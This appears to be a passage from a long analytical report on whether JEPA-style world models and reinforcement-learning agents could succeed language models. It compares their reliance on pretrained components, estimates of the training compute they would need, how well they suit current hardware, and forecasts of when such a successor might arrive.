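V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from images and video without any text, but Assran and colleagues later connected it to a language model so the combined system could answer questions about videos. With a language model of about 8 billion weights, the system scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest and 76.9 on TempCompass, two tests of video understanding. They reported these as the best results for a model of that size.

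V-JEPA 2 needs the added language model to answer in words, but it can recognise actions and help a robot arm move a cup without it. Anyone who builds on V-JEPA 2's encoder still benefits from the compute used to train it.

World models can also reuse vision networks from outside LeCun's programme. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), by Randall Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and LeCun, describes a way to work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. The researchers train a small predictor on top of an existing image encoder, which stays frozen. After the agent has acted, the software estimates the result of another action *a*′ as

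*ẑ*(*a*′) = *z*_observed + pred(*z*, *a*′) − pred(*z*, *a*)

Suppose the model predicts that a boat steered left will end up 10 metres downstream, but a hidden current carries it 12 metres. If the model predicted 4 metres for steering right, the corrected estimate for steering right is 12 + 4 − 10 = 6 metres. The method assumes that the boat would have met the same current and that steering hardly changes the current's effect. It fails for a worn motor that delivers only part of each command, because the shortfall depends on the command. According to HeadTopics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots*, Balestriero suggests its main use is to help a robot retry an action after a surprise.

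In four simulated environments, the predictions explained 38–46 percent of the variation in the true outcomes without the correction and 86–96 percent with it. In 35 to 69 percent of cases, a planner that used the correction could look back at an attempt and find a command that would have reached the goal, compared with 14 to 23 percent for a planner that used the exact simulator but did not use the observed outcome.

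The researchers got these results with DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and MAE, which learned to fill in missing parts of images. They also tried other encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text. For the simulated robot hand, the corrected predictions explained 81 to 89 percent of the variation with each of the seven encoders, and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, did best. Learning from text did not appear to make an encoder more useful for physical prediction in these tests.

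*Counterfactual World Models* came closest to removing the encoder in a test that applied the same correction to raw pixels. In the boat simulation, this left a dark mark and a blurred copy of the boat, and the squared error in the boat's estimated position was nearly six times what it would have been had the planner ignored the outcome. Applying the correction to the encoder's output instead cut that error by more than two thirds. The method therefore needs a learned representation, but not necessarily one taken from an existing model. The main experiments don't test whether an encoder trained from random weights, like LeWorldModel's, would be good enough.

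### Robots that have to read instructions

The robot controllers that LeCun's group has built take goals as pictures. Most developers who want a robot to follow written instructions start with a pretrained vision-language model and train it to output movements. Some now add JEPA features to such a model. *JEPA-VLA* (Miao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave one such model access to V-JEPA 2's representations of the two most recent camera frames. Average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, rose from 61.65 to 69.05 percent. Nearly all the gain came from tasks that involved spatial relations or many steps. Success on long tasks rose from 25.8 to 41.0 percent, while success on tasks that mainly tested instruction-following didn't improve.

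*Juno* (2026) also puts JEPA features into a robot model of this kind and adds predictions of future states. Experiments like these show that a JEPA can supply something the language-based model lacks. They don't test whether the language model adds anything to a JEPA, because both the original and improved versions include the language model.

*La-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses representations from V-JEPA 2.1, but the part that chooses movements started from random weights. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes features such as lighting and camera position, even its smallest model succeeded 86.3 percent of the time. JEPA-WAM, which combines V-JEPA features with a pretrained Qwen2.5 language model, succeeded 77.8 percent of the time. On four tasks with a real robot arm, La-JEPA averaged 17.5 successes in 20 attempts. π0.5, which builds on a vision-language model and has also learned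 from a lot of other robot data, averaged 17.25.

La-JEPA's lead over JEPA-WAM on LIBERO-Plus is the best evidence so far that a robot doesn't need a large language model to choose its movements. But the models differ in much more than the language model, and a better training recipe could explain the lead. When Clémente and colleagues trained La-JEPA without artificially varying the images, its success rate fell by 13 points, which is more than the lead.

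La-JEPA also reuses two existing networks, V-JEPA and the text encoder of FLAN-T5, an older Google language model. Replacing the V-JEPA representations with those from a pretrained video generator lowered success by 10.7 points on LIBERO-Plus and by 28.4 points in the varied scenes of RoboTwin, another simulated benchmark. La-JEPA uses the frozen text encoder to read instructions, and the main experiments don't test the system without it.

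*Vision-Predictor-Action* (Lee, 2026) describes an even smaller robot model that also trains its vision encoder from random weights. The model has fewer than 20 million trainable weights, but its frozen text encoder, taken from CLIP, has 63.4 million. It completed 40 percent of its attempts at LIBERO's long tasks, which Lee notes is below earlier results, including some from models without large-scale pretraining. The low score therefore can't be attributed simply to the lack of a pretrained vision encoder.

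### A pretrained start for reinforcement learning

AlphaProof, a theorem prover Google DeepMind announced in 2024, writes proofs in Lean and earns a reward for each complete one. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

AlphaProof starts from a pretrained language model and adds reinforcement learning and a search similar to AlphaGo Zero's. By Silver and Sutton's count, it first trained on about 100,000 proofs by people and then generated 100 million more through practice. DeepMind also used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean for AlphaProof to practice on.

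Most of AlphaProof's examples came from its own experience, as Silver and Sutton say, but the number of examples doesn't measure how much the pretraining contributed. AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights because even random moves eventually finish a game of Go, and one side wins. Random text in Lean almost never proves anything, so a network that started from zero would have the same problem as AlphaStar without human games. A carefully graded series of easy problems might get around this in mathematics, but DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a version of AlphaProof that starts from random weights.

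Program search systems such as SOAR and AlphaEvolve also depend on pretrained language models.

### What each system would lose

| System | What it inherits | Route | What remains without it | Has an experiment removed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-JEPA's predictor | Llama layers | Copied weights | Similar video recognition, slightly worse answers | Yes, in a short run |
| VL-JEPA's encoders | V-JEPA 2 and EmbeddingGemma | Fixed part; copied weights | Unknown | No, only replaced by other pretrained encoders |
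| V-JEPA 2 for video questions | Language model | Added component | Action recognition and robot planning, but no answers in words | Yes, the encoder also works alone |
| Counterfactual world models | Image encoder | Fixed part | A rule that fails on raw pixels | Partly, in the pixel test |
| JEPA-VLA | Vision-language model and V-JEPA 2 | Copied weights; fixed part | A weaker robot model if only V-JEPA 2 goes | Only V-JEPA 2 |
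| La-JEPA | V-JEPA 2.1 and FLAN-T5's text encoder | Mostly fixed parts | Unknown | No, only V-JEPA 2.1 replaced |
| Vision-Predictor-Action | CLIP's text encoder | Fixed part | Control from goal pictures, if it still works | No |
| AlphaProof | Language model and Gemini's translations | Copied weights; training data | Probably very slow early learning | Apparently not |
| SOAR | Language model | Copied weights | Search without a trained guide | Not in its present form |
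| AlphaEvolve | Gemini models | Guide | Search without a trained guide | No, but a smaller model did worse |

Several systems inherit no weights. LeWorldModel and H-JEPA plan in small simulated worlds, AlphaGo Zero plays Go, and the Tiny Recursive Model and CompressARC solve puzzles. None of these tasks requires understanding language. Every system in the table that takes instructions or questions in words reuses at least part of a pretrained text model.

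### Convenience, or knowledge worth keeping

LeCun's supporters can say that the borrowed parts are a convenience. People give instructions in words, and a developer who wants to study planning has no reason to spend months teaching a machine English. On this view, a text encoder is necessary for communicating with the system but is not the source of its intelligence. La-JEPA's results fit this well, as does the small effect of removing Llama's layers from VL-JEPA. The vision encoders fit it too, since V-JEPA 2 and DINOv2 learned, without any text, a great deal that is useful for acting in the world.

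Supporters of language models can answer that text contains knowledge that would be very hard to acquire any other way. A camera can show a pill on a table, but not what disease it treats or why someone shouldn't take it with alcohol. A system that had to learn such facts from experience would need an enormous number of trials, some of them dangerous. If successors are to do what language models do now, they will need this knowledge, and copying it is much easier than rediscovering it.

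The published tests favour the first view, but they mostly used tasks where that view is most likely to be right. Moving a cup or counting objects takes little knowledge from books. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose questions that depend more on perception than on knowledge or reasoning. That was sensible for testing a vision model, but it means their experiment can't show how useful Llama's knowledge is on other kinds of task. AlphaProof would be a much harder test for the first view, because mathematics is one of the areas where language models have learned most from text.

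An experiment with VL-JEPA's design could separate the two explanations. Researchers would train several versions on the same videos with captions written by people. One version would start with all its borrowed weights, others would each start with random weights in one network, and one would start entirely from random weights. Another should start with Llama's weights shuffled within each layer. Shuffling would destroy what Llama had learned but keep the typical size of its weights, which alone can make training easier.

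The researchers would have to keep training until the scores levelled off and record the compute each version used. They would also need some questions that a viewer could answer from the video alone and others that required outside knowledge, such as what the pill is for. If the versions that started from random weights caught up on both kinds, the borrowed weights would only save compute, and the extra compute the random versions used would be the amount saved. If the random versions caught up only on the first kind, the inherited knowledge would matter for the second.

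They might still close that gap with more training text. A version that needed about as much text as Llama was trained on would no longer depend on Llama's weights, but only because it had itself gone through the equivalent of language model pretraining.

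## How much compute a successor would need

A successor that starts from random weights would have to learn everything in its own training, and nobody knows how much compute that would take. Estimates based on the human brain go as low as about a thousandth of what GPT-4 used, while those based on reinforcement learning in games go beyond what any language model has used so far. Some people expect a successor to need about as much compute as today's models, because developers will spend whatever they can afford on any method that works.

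### Far less, judging by the brain

Byrnes, who thinks the cortex runs a learning algorithm that nobody has found, gives the lowest estimate. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), he counts signals. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a spike (a brief electrical pulse) somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second. He allows one FLOP per spike:

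10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

Byrnes takes this method from a report by Joe Carlsmith, who allowed for more synapses and for 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, giving up to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Byrnes defends the low end with an analogy. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. Likewise, someone who understood the brain's algorithm could program it directly without simulating neurons. The principle is sound, but Byrnes guesses that the reduction in compute is about a hundredfold and admits that he doesn't justify that figure.

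Byrnes thinks there is a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC could run an AI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. His estimate is for a few years after researchers learn how to build such an AI, once engineers have made the software efficient. The PC would use Nvidia's RTX 4090 card, which is rated at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. When he wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for an AI that matches people was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, over 3,000 times as much, even though he considers the Metaculus test easier to pass than matching von Neumann.

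The figures above are for running the system. For training, Byrnes observes that raising a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of the engineer's work. He cites Holden Karnofsky's estimate that the same ratio for AI could be several hundred million. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second a person has used about 10²³ FLOP by the age of 30.

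In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes claims the successor will need a thousand times less training compute than language models used in 2022. A footnote gives his baseline as GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so he means about 2 × 10²² FLOP. He also expects training to take a couple of weeks on hardware such as ten H100 chips, or perhaps "many months" on one gaming card, though his estimates don't obviously agree with one another.

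| Basis | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| 30 years at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 9.5 × 10²² |
| A thousandth of GPT-4 | 2 × 10²² |
| 30 years at 10¹³ FLOP per second | 9.5 × 10²¹ |
| Ten H100s for two weeks, at 40 percent of peak speed | 4.8 × 10²¹ |
| One RTX 4090 for a year, at its rated speed | 2.6 × 10²¹ |

The thousandfold claim fits the brain estimate. Byrnes calls 10¹⁴ FLOP per second "a very conservative upper bound" and prefers the slower firing rate in a footnote, so a thousandth of GPT-4's compute falls between his low and high figures.

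The claims about hardware are less consistent. If one card can only just keep up with one person, it can't get through 30 years of learning in a year unless the algorithm needs far less than 10¹³ FLOP per second or the system needs far less experience than a person. Byrnes assumes that training will run more than 100 times faster than human learning, partly because many chips can work in parallel and partly because people learn inefficiently, but only the second reason reduces the number of operations. The figures could also be consistent if the unknown algorithm suits the chip very well, because the card can reach about 10¹⁵ operations per second when multiplying large matrices at low precision. At that speed, 2 × 10²² FLOP would take less than eight months.

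Byrnes's June 2024 corrections to the 2023 essay concern memory, so they don't settle this. He had estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes. After a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised 9,000 books, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes but kept his 75 percent estimate. The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so a system near the new limit wouldn't fit on it all at once. Byrnes's best defence is that most of what a person knows is not in use at any given moment.

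### Evolution, and inefficient first versions

Most brain-based estimates are much higher. *Interpreting AI compute trends*, from AI Impacts, gives a median of about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (7 million petaflop/s-days) for simulating an 18-year childhood. Its range runs from 2 × 10²² to 6 × 10³³ FLOP, and Byrnes's estimate falls near the bottom. Some of the estimates include simulating the chemistry inside cells, and it's hard to see why an AI would need that. The range mostly reflects disagreement about how much biological detail matters, and better measurements of the brain wouldn't narrow it much.

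Even a correct figure for one lifetime might leave out most of the training. Evolution shaped the newborn brain over millions of lives, and a developer who starts from random weights doesn't have the benefit of that process. If evolution's contribution equaled a million lifetimes of 10²³ FLOP each, the total would be 10²⁹ FLOP, far beyond any training run so far.

Byrnes replies that evolution mainly chose settings, such as the layout of the network and how fast each part learns, and that a small team could find these by trial and error. The small size of the genome supports him by limiting how much evolution can have stored, but it doesn't show that the settings were easy to find, because even a small amount of information can take a long search to find. Researchers would have to do this search only once, so evolution is a better argument that discovering the method will take a lot of compute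 than that each training run will afterwards.

In a comment objecting to *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt says he expects the first working systems to need something like 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime, or 10²⁶ FLOP by Byrnes's upper figure. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Based on AlphaGo Zero's progress, he also estimates that going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more compute.

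In a later essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), Byrnes argues that researchers usually get close to a method's best possible efficiency quite soon. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, not counting the transformer itself and one correction to how developers scaled it. He adds that careful engineering might make a hasty first implementation about 20 times faster on the same hardware, after which such gains run out.

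He stresses that he isn't an expert on training language models. But even if he is right, his two factors multiply to nearly 200, and an early version could easily need that many times more compute than a mature one. That would turn 2 × 10²² FLOP into the equivalent of 4 × 10²⁴, a fifth of GPT-4's compute. This is still small by the standards of large developers, but one gaming card could no longer supply it.

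### More, if an agent has to discover what text supplies

Byrnes compares his successor to AlphaZero, which learned to play games from scratch. Published estimates suggest that training such programs can take a great deal of compute. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, alexlyzhov (2021) calculated about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the training time and an assumed 33 percent utilisation. He put AlphaGo Zero at about the same. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found a 300,000-fold increase in compute between those two systems. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would give about 1.5 × 10²³ for AlphaGo Zero.

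So learning a single board game took more compute than Byrnes's highest figure for 30 years of human life. It took about half to two thirds as much as training GPT-3, which could write, translate and answer questions on thousands of subjects. Jacob Cannell, a critic of Byrnes's hardware estimates, puts the GPT-3 figure at 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

One reason is that a reward carries very little information. If a trial succeeds with probability *p*, its result tells the learner on average

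−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits.

The result of an evenly matched game gives 1 bit of information, the most that a win-or-loss result can give on average. If an attempt succeeds once in a thousand times, each result gives an average of about 0.011 bits. At one success in a million, the average is about 0.00002 bits, because the learner nearly always fails, as it expected. A language model that gave the next token a probability of one in eight gets 3 bits from seeing it. The learner with a one-in-a-million chance of success would need about 140,000 attempts to get as much.

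AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run produced 29 million games, according to the passage quoted in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*. Their results contain at most 29 million bits, or 3.6 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, a language model would get the same amount of information from about 10 million tokens, or roughly a hundred novels.

AlphaGo Zero became superhuman with so little data because it used computation instead. It simulated 1,600 continuations for each move, or some 340,000 in a typical game of about 211 moves. This search gave the network much more detailed feedback than the final score could, but it was expensive. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that even the shorter, three-day run used 6,380 of Google's TPU chips for self-play, and that renting them in 2018 would have cost about $3 million.

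A general agent would presumably need a much larger network than AlphaGo Zero's. One of AI Impacts' milestones is the compute needed to simulate a human brain while it plays as many games as AlphaGo Zero did. At an hour per game and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 29 million games would take about 10²⁵ FLOP, half as much as GPT-4's training. If the agent had to learn 100 skills of the same difficulty, and learning one didn't help with the next, the total would be about 10²⁷ FLOP. Simulating the agent's surroundings would also take compute. A Go board needs almost none, but a laboratory or a society of other agents could need more than the learning itself.

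People learn Go from far fewer games. A professional who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000, about 1/400 as many as AlphaGo Zero. If the brain-sized agent played only 73,000 games, it would need about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, close to Byrnes's figure. Much of the gap between the low and high estimates therefore comes from different assumptions about how many attempts the successor needs to learn each skill.

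There are good reasons to expect a successor to need fewer attempts than AlphaGo Zero did. Skills overlap, so the hundredth should take fewer attempts to learn than the first. An agent also receives far more information than its reward. Every camera image contains thousands of bits, and an agent that learns to predict what it will see gets a signal from each step, including the failed ones. Dreamer learned Minecraft largely this way.

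Even an efficient learner would need many trials to rediscover some of the facts in text, such as the side effects of drugs. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, doesn't appear to have said how much compute it expects to need. With today's reinforcement learning, training a system as broad as a language model would probably take more compute than training a language model does, and perhaps far more. Reducing that amount greatly would require a better algorithm, which nobody has yet shown.

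### About the same, if developers spend what they have

World models have plenty of video to learn from. YouTube has said that its users upload 500 hours a minute, or about 260 million hours a year. Suppose a model divides each second of video into 500 pieces and treats each piece like a token. A hundred million hours would give 1.8 × 10¹⁴ pieces. By the European Commission's formula, training a model with 100 billion weights on them once would take about 10²⁶ FLOP. That is in the same range as the compute used to train the largest language models, and a developer could easily use more by adding weights or video.

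A developer may not need that much compute. In language models, though, each gain in efficiency has gone along with bigger training runs, because a company that can get more from each FLOP has more reason to buy them. Byrnes accepts that bigger versions of his proposed successor would almost certainly be smarter too. If he is right about the brain, a gaming card would be enough for human-level ability, but companies would still fill data centres to get beyond it. AMI Labs, LeCun's company, could already afford a big run. Half of its $1.03 billion would buy about 170 million chip-hours at $3 each.

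VL-JEPA, the model that predicts a representation of an answer instead of its words, gives an idea of what this line of research has spent so far. Chen and colleagues pretrained it for four weeks on 24 machines with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips each:

192 chips × 28 days × 86,400 seconds = 4.6 × 10⁸ chip-seconds

An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, 989 trillion operations per second. Assuming 40 percent of peak, the total is about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. At the 15 to 35 percent that Epoch AI considers normal for pretraining, the total would be 0.7 to 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A further two and a half days of training on questions and other tasks adds about 9 percent.

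Language models have used far more compute than VL-JEPA. GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about 100 times as much. One of the highest published estimates, Epoch AI's for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or well over 2,000 times as much. Chip-hours can be compared without guessing how busy the chips were. VL-JEPA's pretraining took about 129,000 chip-hours. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives 2.788 million for DeepSeek-V3, on a related chip, and 30.84 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model, or 22 and 239 times as many.

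These ratios are weak evidence of how much compute a successor would need, because the models do such different things. Unlike VL-JEPA, GPT-4 could write software and pass professional exams. Nobody knows whether VL-JEPA's method could do the same, or how much compute it would need. The 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP figure also excludes the earlier training runs that produced the networks VL-JEPA reuses.

Comparing VL-JEPA with other vision models is fairer but still imperfect. It was trained on 3.3 billion samples, against 86 billion for the largest Perception Encoder, and classified videos better on average. But some of its samples were video clips with 8 or 32 frames, which take more compute than a single image. The best evidence that its method is more efficient is still the controlled experiment in which it wrote better captions than a token-predicting model after training on the same number of examples.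 That experiment used small models and short training runs, so its results may not hold at larger scale.

### Why small experiments can mislead

An advantage measured on small models stays the same at larger sizes only if the two methods' scaling curves are parallel. The LSTM and the transformer are the best-studied case of curves that aren't parallel. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers trained on the same text. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens, which had more text before them to use. Byrnes cites this as evidence that the curves can differ, but it supports him only in part, because the paper compared networks by number of weights, and networks of equal size can take different amounts of compute to train.

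In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer. They trained networks of several sizes and fitted a curve to the best results for each design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Their curves put the gap at about 77 times for the compute of a typical notable model in 2017. Extrapolating to 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

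The savings from most other improvements hardly depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes to the transformer's internal functions, its way of marking word order and the rule for updating its weights, which together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The improvements also overlapped, so when the researchers combined all the changes they had studied, including the switch from LSTMs, the total gain on small models was 7.9-fold rather than the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains.

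Gundlach and colleagues conclude that two changes account for 88 percent of the progress they can explain up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. These are the transformer and the 2022 discovery that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. Both improved efficiency more at larger compute budgets. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the gain for a very small model was less than a factor of 100.

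The large numbers are extrapolated far beyond these experiments, in which the biggest transformer had 29 million weights. A modest error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change them a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The existence of a transformer advantage is better supported, since earlier estimates by others also put it at 20 to 60 times at moderate scale.

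Suppose a new method needs twice as much compute as a transformer in tests at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It matches the transformer at 10¹⁹ FLOP and is 64 times as efficient at 10²⁵, but most laboratories would have dropped it after the first test. Now suppose another method is ten times as efficient as the transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but its relative efficiency halves with every tenfold increase. At 10²⁵ FLOP it needs about 13 times as much compute as the transformer. AXIOM, Monty and LeWorldModel all learn small problems with little compute, but nobody has trained them at enough different sizes to know whether their relative efficiency rises or falls with scale.

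The difficulty is worse for a system that learns from scratch, because a short test may end before the abilities of interest appear. If full training took 10²² FLOP over the equivalent of a 30-year life, a test with 10¹⁸ FLOP would correspond to roughly the first day, and a poor benchmark score at that point wouldn't rule out later learning.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* accepts that many past improvements worked better at scale, but calls this only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to future progress. Even so, supporters of a particular new method need to train it at several sizes, across a wide range of compute, before anyone can say what a large version would require.

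### Whether today's chips suit the new methods

Counting FLOP treats every operation as equally fast, but on real hardware some take much longer than others. Graphics chips multiply large tables of numbers quickly but are much slower at fetching those numbers from memory. Cannell cites chips from around 2022 that could carry out up to 10¹⁵ operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes. Such a chip has to use each byte about 1,000 times to run at full speed. This is easy in language model training because the software applies each weight to thousands of tokens at once.

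JEPAs fit these chips well. They use much the same kinds of network as language and vision models, and the software can process many video clips at once. Planning also suits the chips, because the world model can simulate hundreds of candidate action sequences in parallel. The steps within each sequence must still be simulated in order, so a robot that plans far ahead will have to wait, no matter how many chips it has.

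Reinforcement learning wastes more of the hardware's capacity than pretraining does. The chips often sit idle while a simulator runs, sometimes on ordinary processors, or until the slowest of many games ends. Such problems help explain why Epoch AI assumes a lower share of peak speed for reinforcement learning. Silver's plan to train agents in simulation can reduce the waste by running thousands of copies that share the same weights. Sutton's design suits the hardware much less, because a single agent that updates itself at every moment may use each weight only once or twice before moving to the next. On a chip that needs 1,000 uses per byte to stay busy, nearly all the capacity would be idle.

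Cannell raises a similar objection with Byrnes in the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He accepts an estimate of about 10¹⁴ spikes per second for the brain, but points out that each neuron connects to only a few of the others. A gaming card reaches its top speed on dense tables, which have few zeros. To use that speed, the software would have to fill in the missing connections with zeros and multiply by them, which raises the requirement to about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. If it skipped the zeros, it would need to fetch about 10¹⁴ bytes per second, which would take 100 cards.

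Byrnes answers that the brain's knowledge would compress into far less space than its synapses suggest, so the software wouldn't need to fetch as much. Cannell replies that compressed knowledge takes more computation to use. Neither can prove his point without the algorithm. Running many copies at once would reduce the fetching per copy, since copies with the same weights could share each weight fetched. But brain-like systems that kept learning from separate experiences would soon have different weights.

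Program search depends least on graphics chips, because testing a million short programs means following a million different sequences of instructions, which ordinary processors do better. The network that guides the search still runs best on graphics chips, but counting only its FLOPs can miss much of the total compute, especially if scoring each candidate takes a long simulation.

Special-purpose chips could change some of this. AlphaGo Zero already used TPUs, which Google designed for neural networks. Neuromorphic chips place memory beside the circuits that compute, as the brain does, so they could handle sparse connections and constant small updates with much less fetching. They would also save energy, but Byrnes doubts that this matters much. A system using 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts would consume about $2 of electricity an hour, less than the minimum wage where he lives. If Cannell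 is right that a brain-like system needs 100 gaming cards instead of one, Byrnes is wrong that human-level AI could run on a home PC, but the system would still fit in a small part of an existing data centre.

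## When a successor could arrive, and whether compute trends can date it

Before anyone can build a successor, someone has to discover the method and someone has to be able to afford the compute. The arrival date therefore depends on whichever happens later:

arrival = the later of (discovery, affordability) + time to develop and train

Compute trends bear directly only on when a successor would become affordable. They can give a date for that only if the forecaster knows how much compute the method needs.

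### The two dates, with invented numbers

Suppose the compute is already affordable and researchers have a 5 percent chance of finding the method in any given year. The chance that they find it within *n* years is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40 percent for ten years and passes 50 percent in the fourteenth. Even if the largest training runs grew a thousandfold in the meantime, that wouldn't directly raise these chances, because researchers already had enough compute.

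Now suppose the successor needs 100 times as much compute as today's largest run, and the largest runs grow fivefold a year. Such a run becomes affordable after

log 100 ÷ log 5 ≈ 2.9 years,

whatever the date of discovery. With the same 5 percent yearly chance, there is only a 14 percent probability that researchers find the method before then and have to wait for the compute. The average delay from waiting is less than three months, and the chance of having both the method and the compute within ten years is still 40 percent.

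The table applies the same assumptions to some of the compute estimates discussed earlier. It starts from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP needed | Affordable | Chance that the method has to wait for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's brain-like successor | 2 × 10²² | Already | 0% |
| Greenblatt's first working systems | 10²⁶ | Already | 0% |
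| A brain-sized agent learning 100 skills as hard as Go | 10²⁷ | After 5 months | 2% |
| A million human lifetimes, to stand in for evolution | 10²⁹ | After 3.3 years | 16% |
| AI Impacts' highest figure for simulating a childhood | 6 × 10³³ | After 10 years | 41% |

Unless the requirement is near the top of this range, the date depends mostly on when someone discovers the successor. If Byrnes's figure is right, the compute has been available since at least 2017, when DeepMind used about seven times that amount on AlphaGo Zero. If the yearly chance of discovery had been 20 percent, nine years without one would be fairly surprising, with a probability of only 13 percent. But the probability is 63 percent for a yearly chance of 5 percent and 83 percent for 2 percent, so the wait hardly helps us choose between those two. They imply quite different chances of a discovery in the next ten years,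 40 percent and 18 percent.

### Guessing the chance of discovery

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates the wait from Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. In its usual form, if *a* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting at least *t* more years is

*a* ÷ (*a* + *t*).

The transformer is nine years old, so a comparable breakthrough has an even chance of arriving within nine more years and a 25 percent chance within three. A breakthrough as large as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, has an even chance of arriving within 16 years and a 25 percent chance within about five.

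The essay concludes that someone who thinks AGI needs a new method still has no reason to dismiss the chance that AGI arrives in the next few years. That seems right, but the evidence for the essay's numbers is weak. The rule uses no information about AI except two dates, which were chosen with knowledge of which discoveries turned out to matter. It also gives the chance of a breakthrough of a certain size, which might not be the one AGI needs. The essay predicts a shorter wait than the rule gives because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. That could be true, but if each discovery is harder than the last, the extra researchers may only keep the pace constant.

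Some commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* think even five to ten years is too soon to expect a different method. One argued that people have such short forecasts only because language models have succeeded. If those models stall, he saw no compelling reason to expect anything much better within a decade, since neuroscientists have worked on the brain for a long time without finding its core algorithm.

### How cheap compute could speed up discovery

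A reply to that comment, in the discussion under Byrnes's post of 23 June 2025, gives the best argument that compute still matters when a single run is already affordable. Its writer put a human lifetime's computation at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and estimated that this much compute cost roughly $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. A laboratory with $10 million for experiments could then afford more than 300 lifetime-sized runs, up from about 50.

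The starting price is probably somewhat low. At $3 per chip-hour, with H100 chips running at 40 percent of peak speed, the same run would cost about $630,000. But the argument depends more on the price falling than on where it starts. Cheap compute would let researchers fully train many systems instead of dropping ideas after short tests that may reveal little.

It is hard to say how much this raises the chance of discovery. Suppose the yearly chance starts at 5 percent and rises by one percentage point each time the price halves, which on these figures takes a little under two years. The chance of discovery within ten years is then about 54 percent, compared with 40 percent if the yearly chance stayed at 5 percent. If the yearly chance instead grew in proportion to the number of affordable runs, discovery would be certain by the ninth year. Nobody has measured which assumption is more accurate,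 so forecasters can arrive at very different dates depending on which they choose.

Byrnes's account suggests the effect is small. He thinks progress depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results, and toy models are already cheap. The commenter didn't think cheap compute and growing research investment could by themselves justify much more than a 25 percent chance of AGI within ten years. If progress with language models stalled, he would put the chance at around 20 percent, equivalent to a constant chance of about 2 percent a year.

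The same prices are a reason to doubt the last row of the table. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $19 billion at the time it became the largest, which the richest technology companies could afford. The 6 × 10³³ FLOP run would cost more than $80 trillion, a large share of the world's annual output. Growth in compute would have to slow long before then, unless chips improved much faster than the commenter expects.

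### The lifetime anchor and Yudkowsky's objection

*Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried in 2020 to forecast when AI would become as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation the brain does, how much training a comparable AI would need, and when someone could pay for it. One of her reference points, the lifetime anchor, assumes that this training would take about as much computation as a person's brain does while they grow up.

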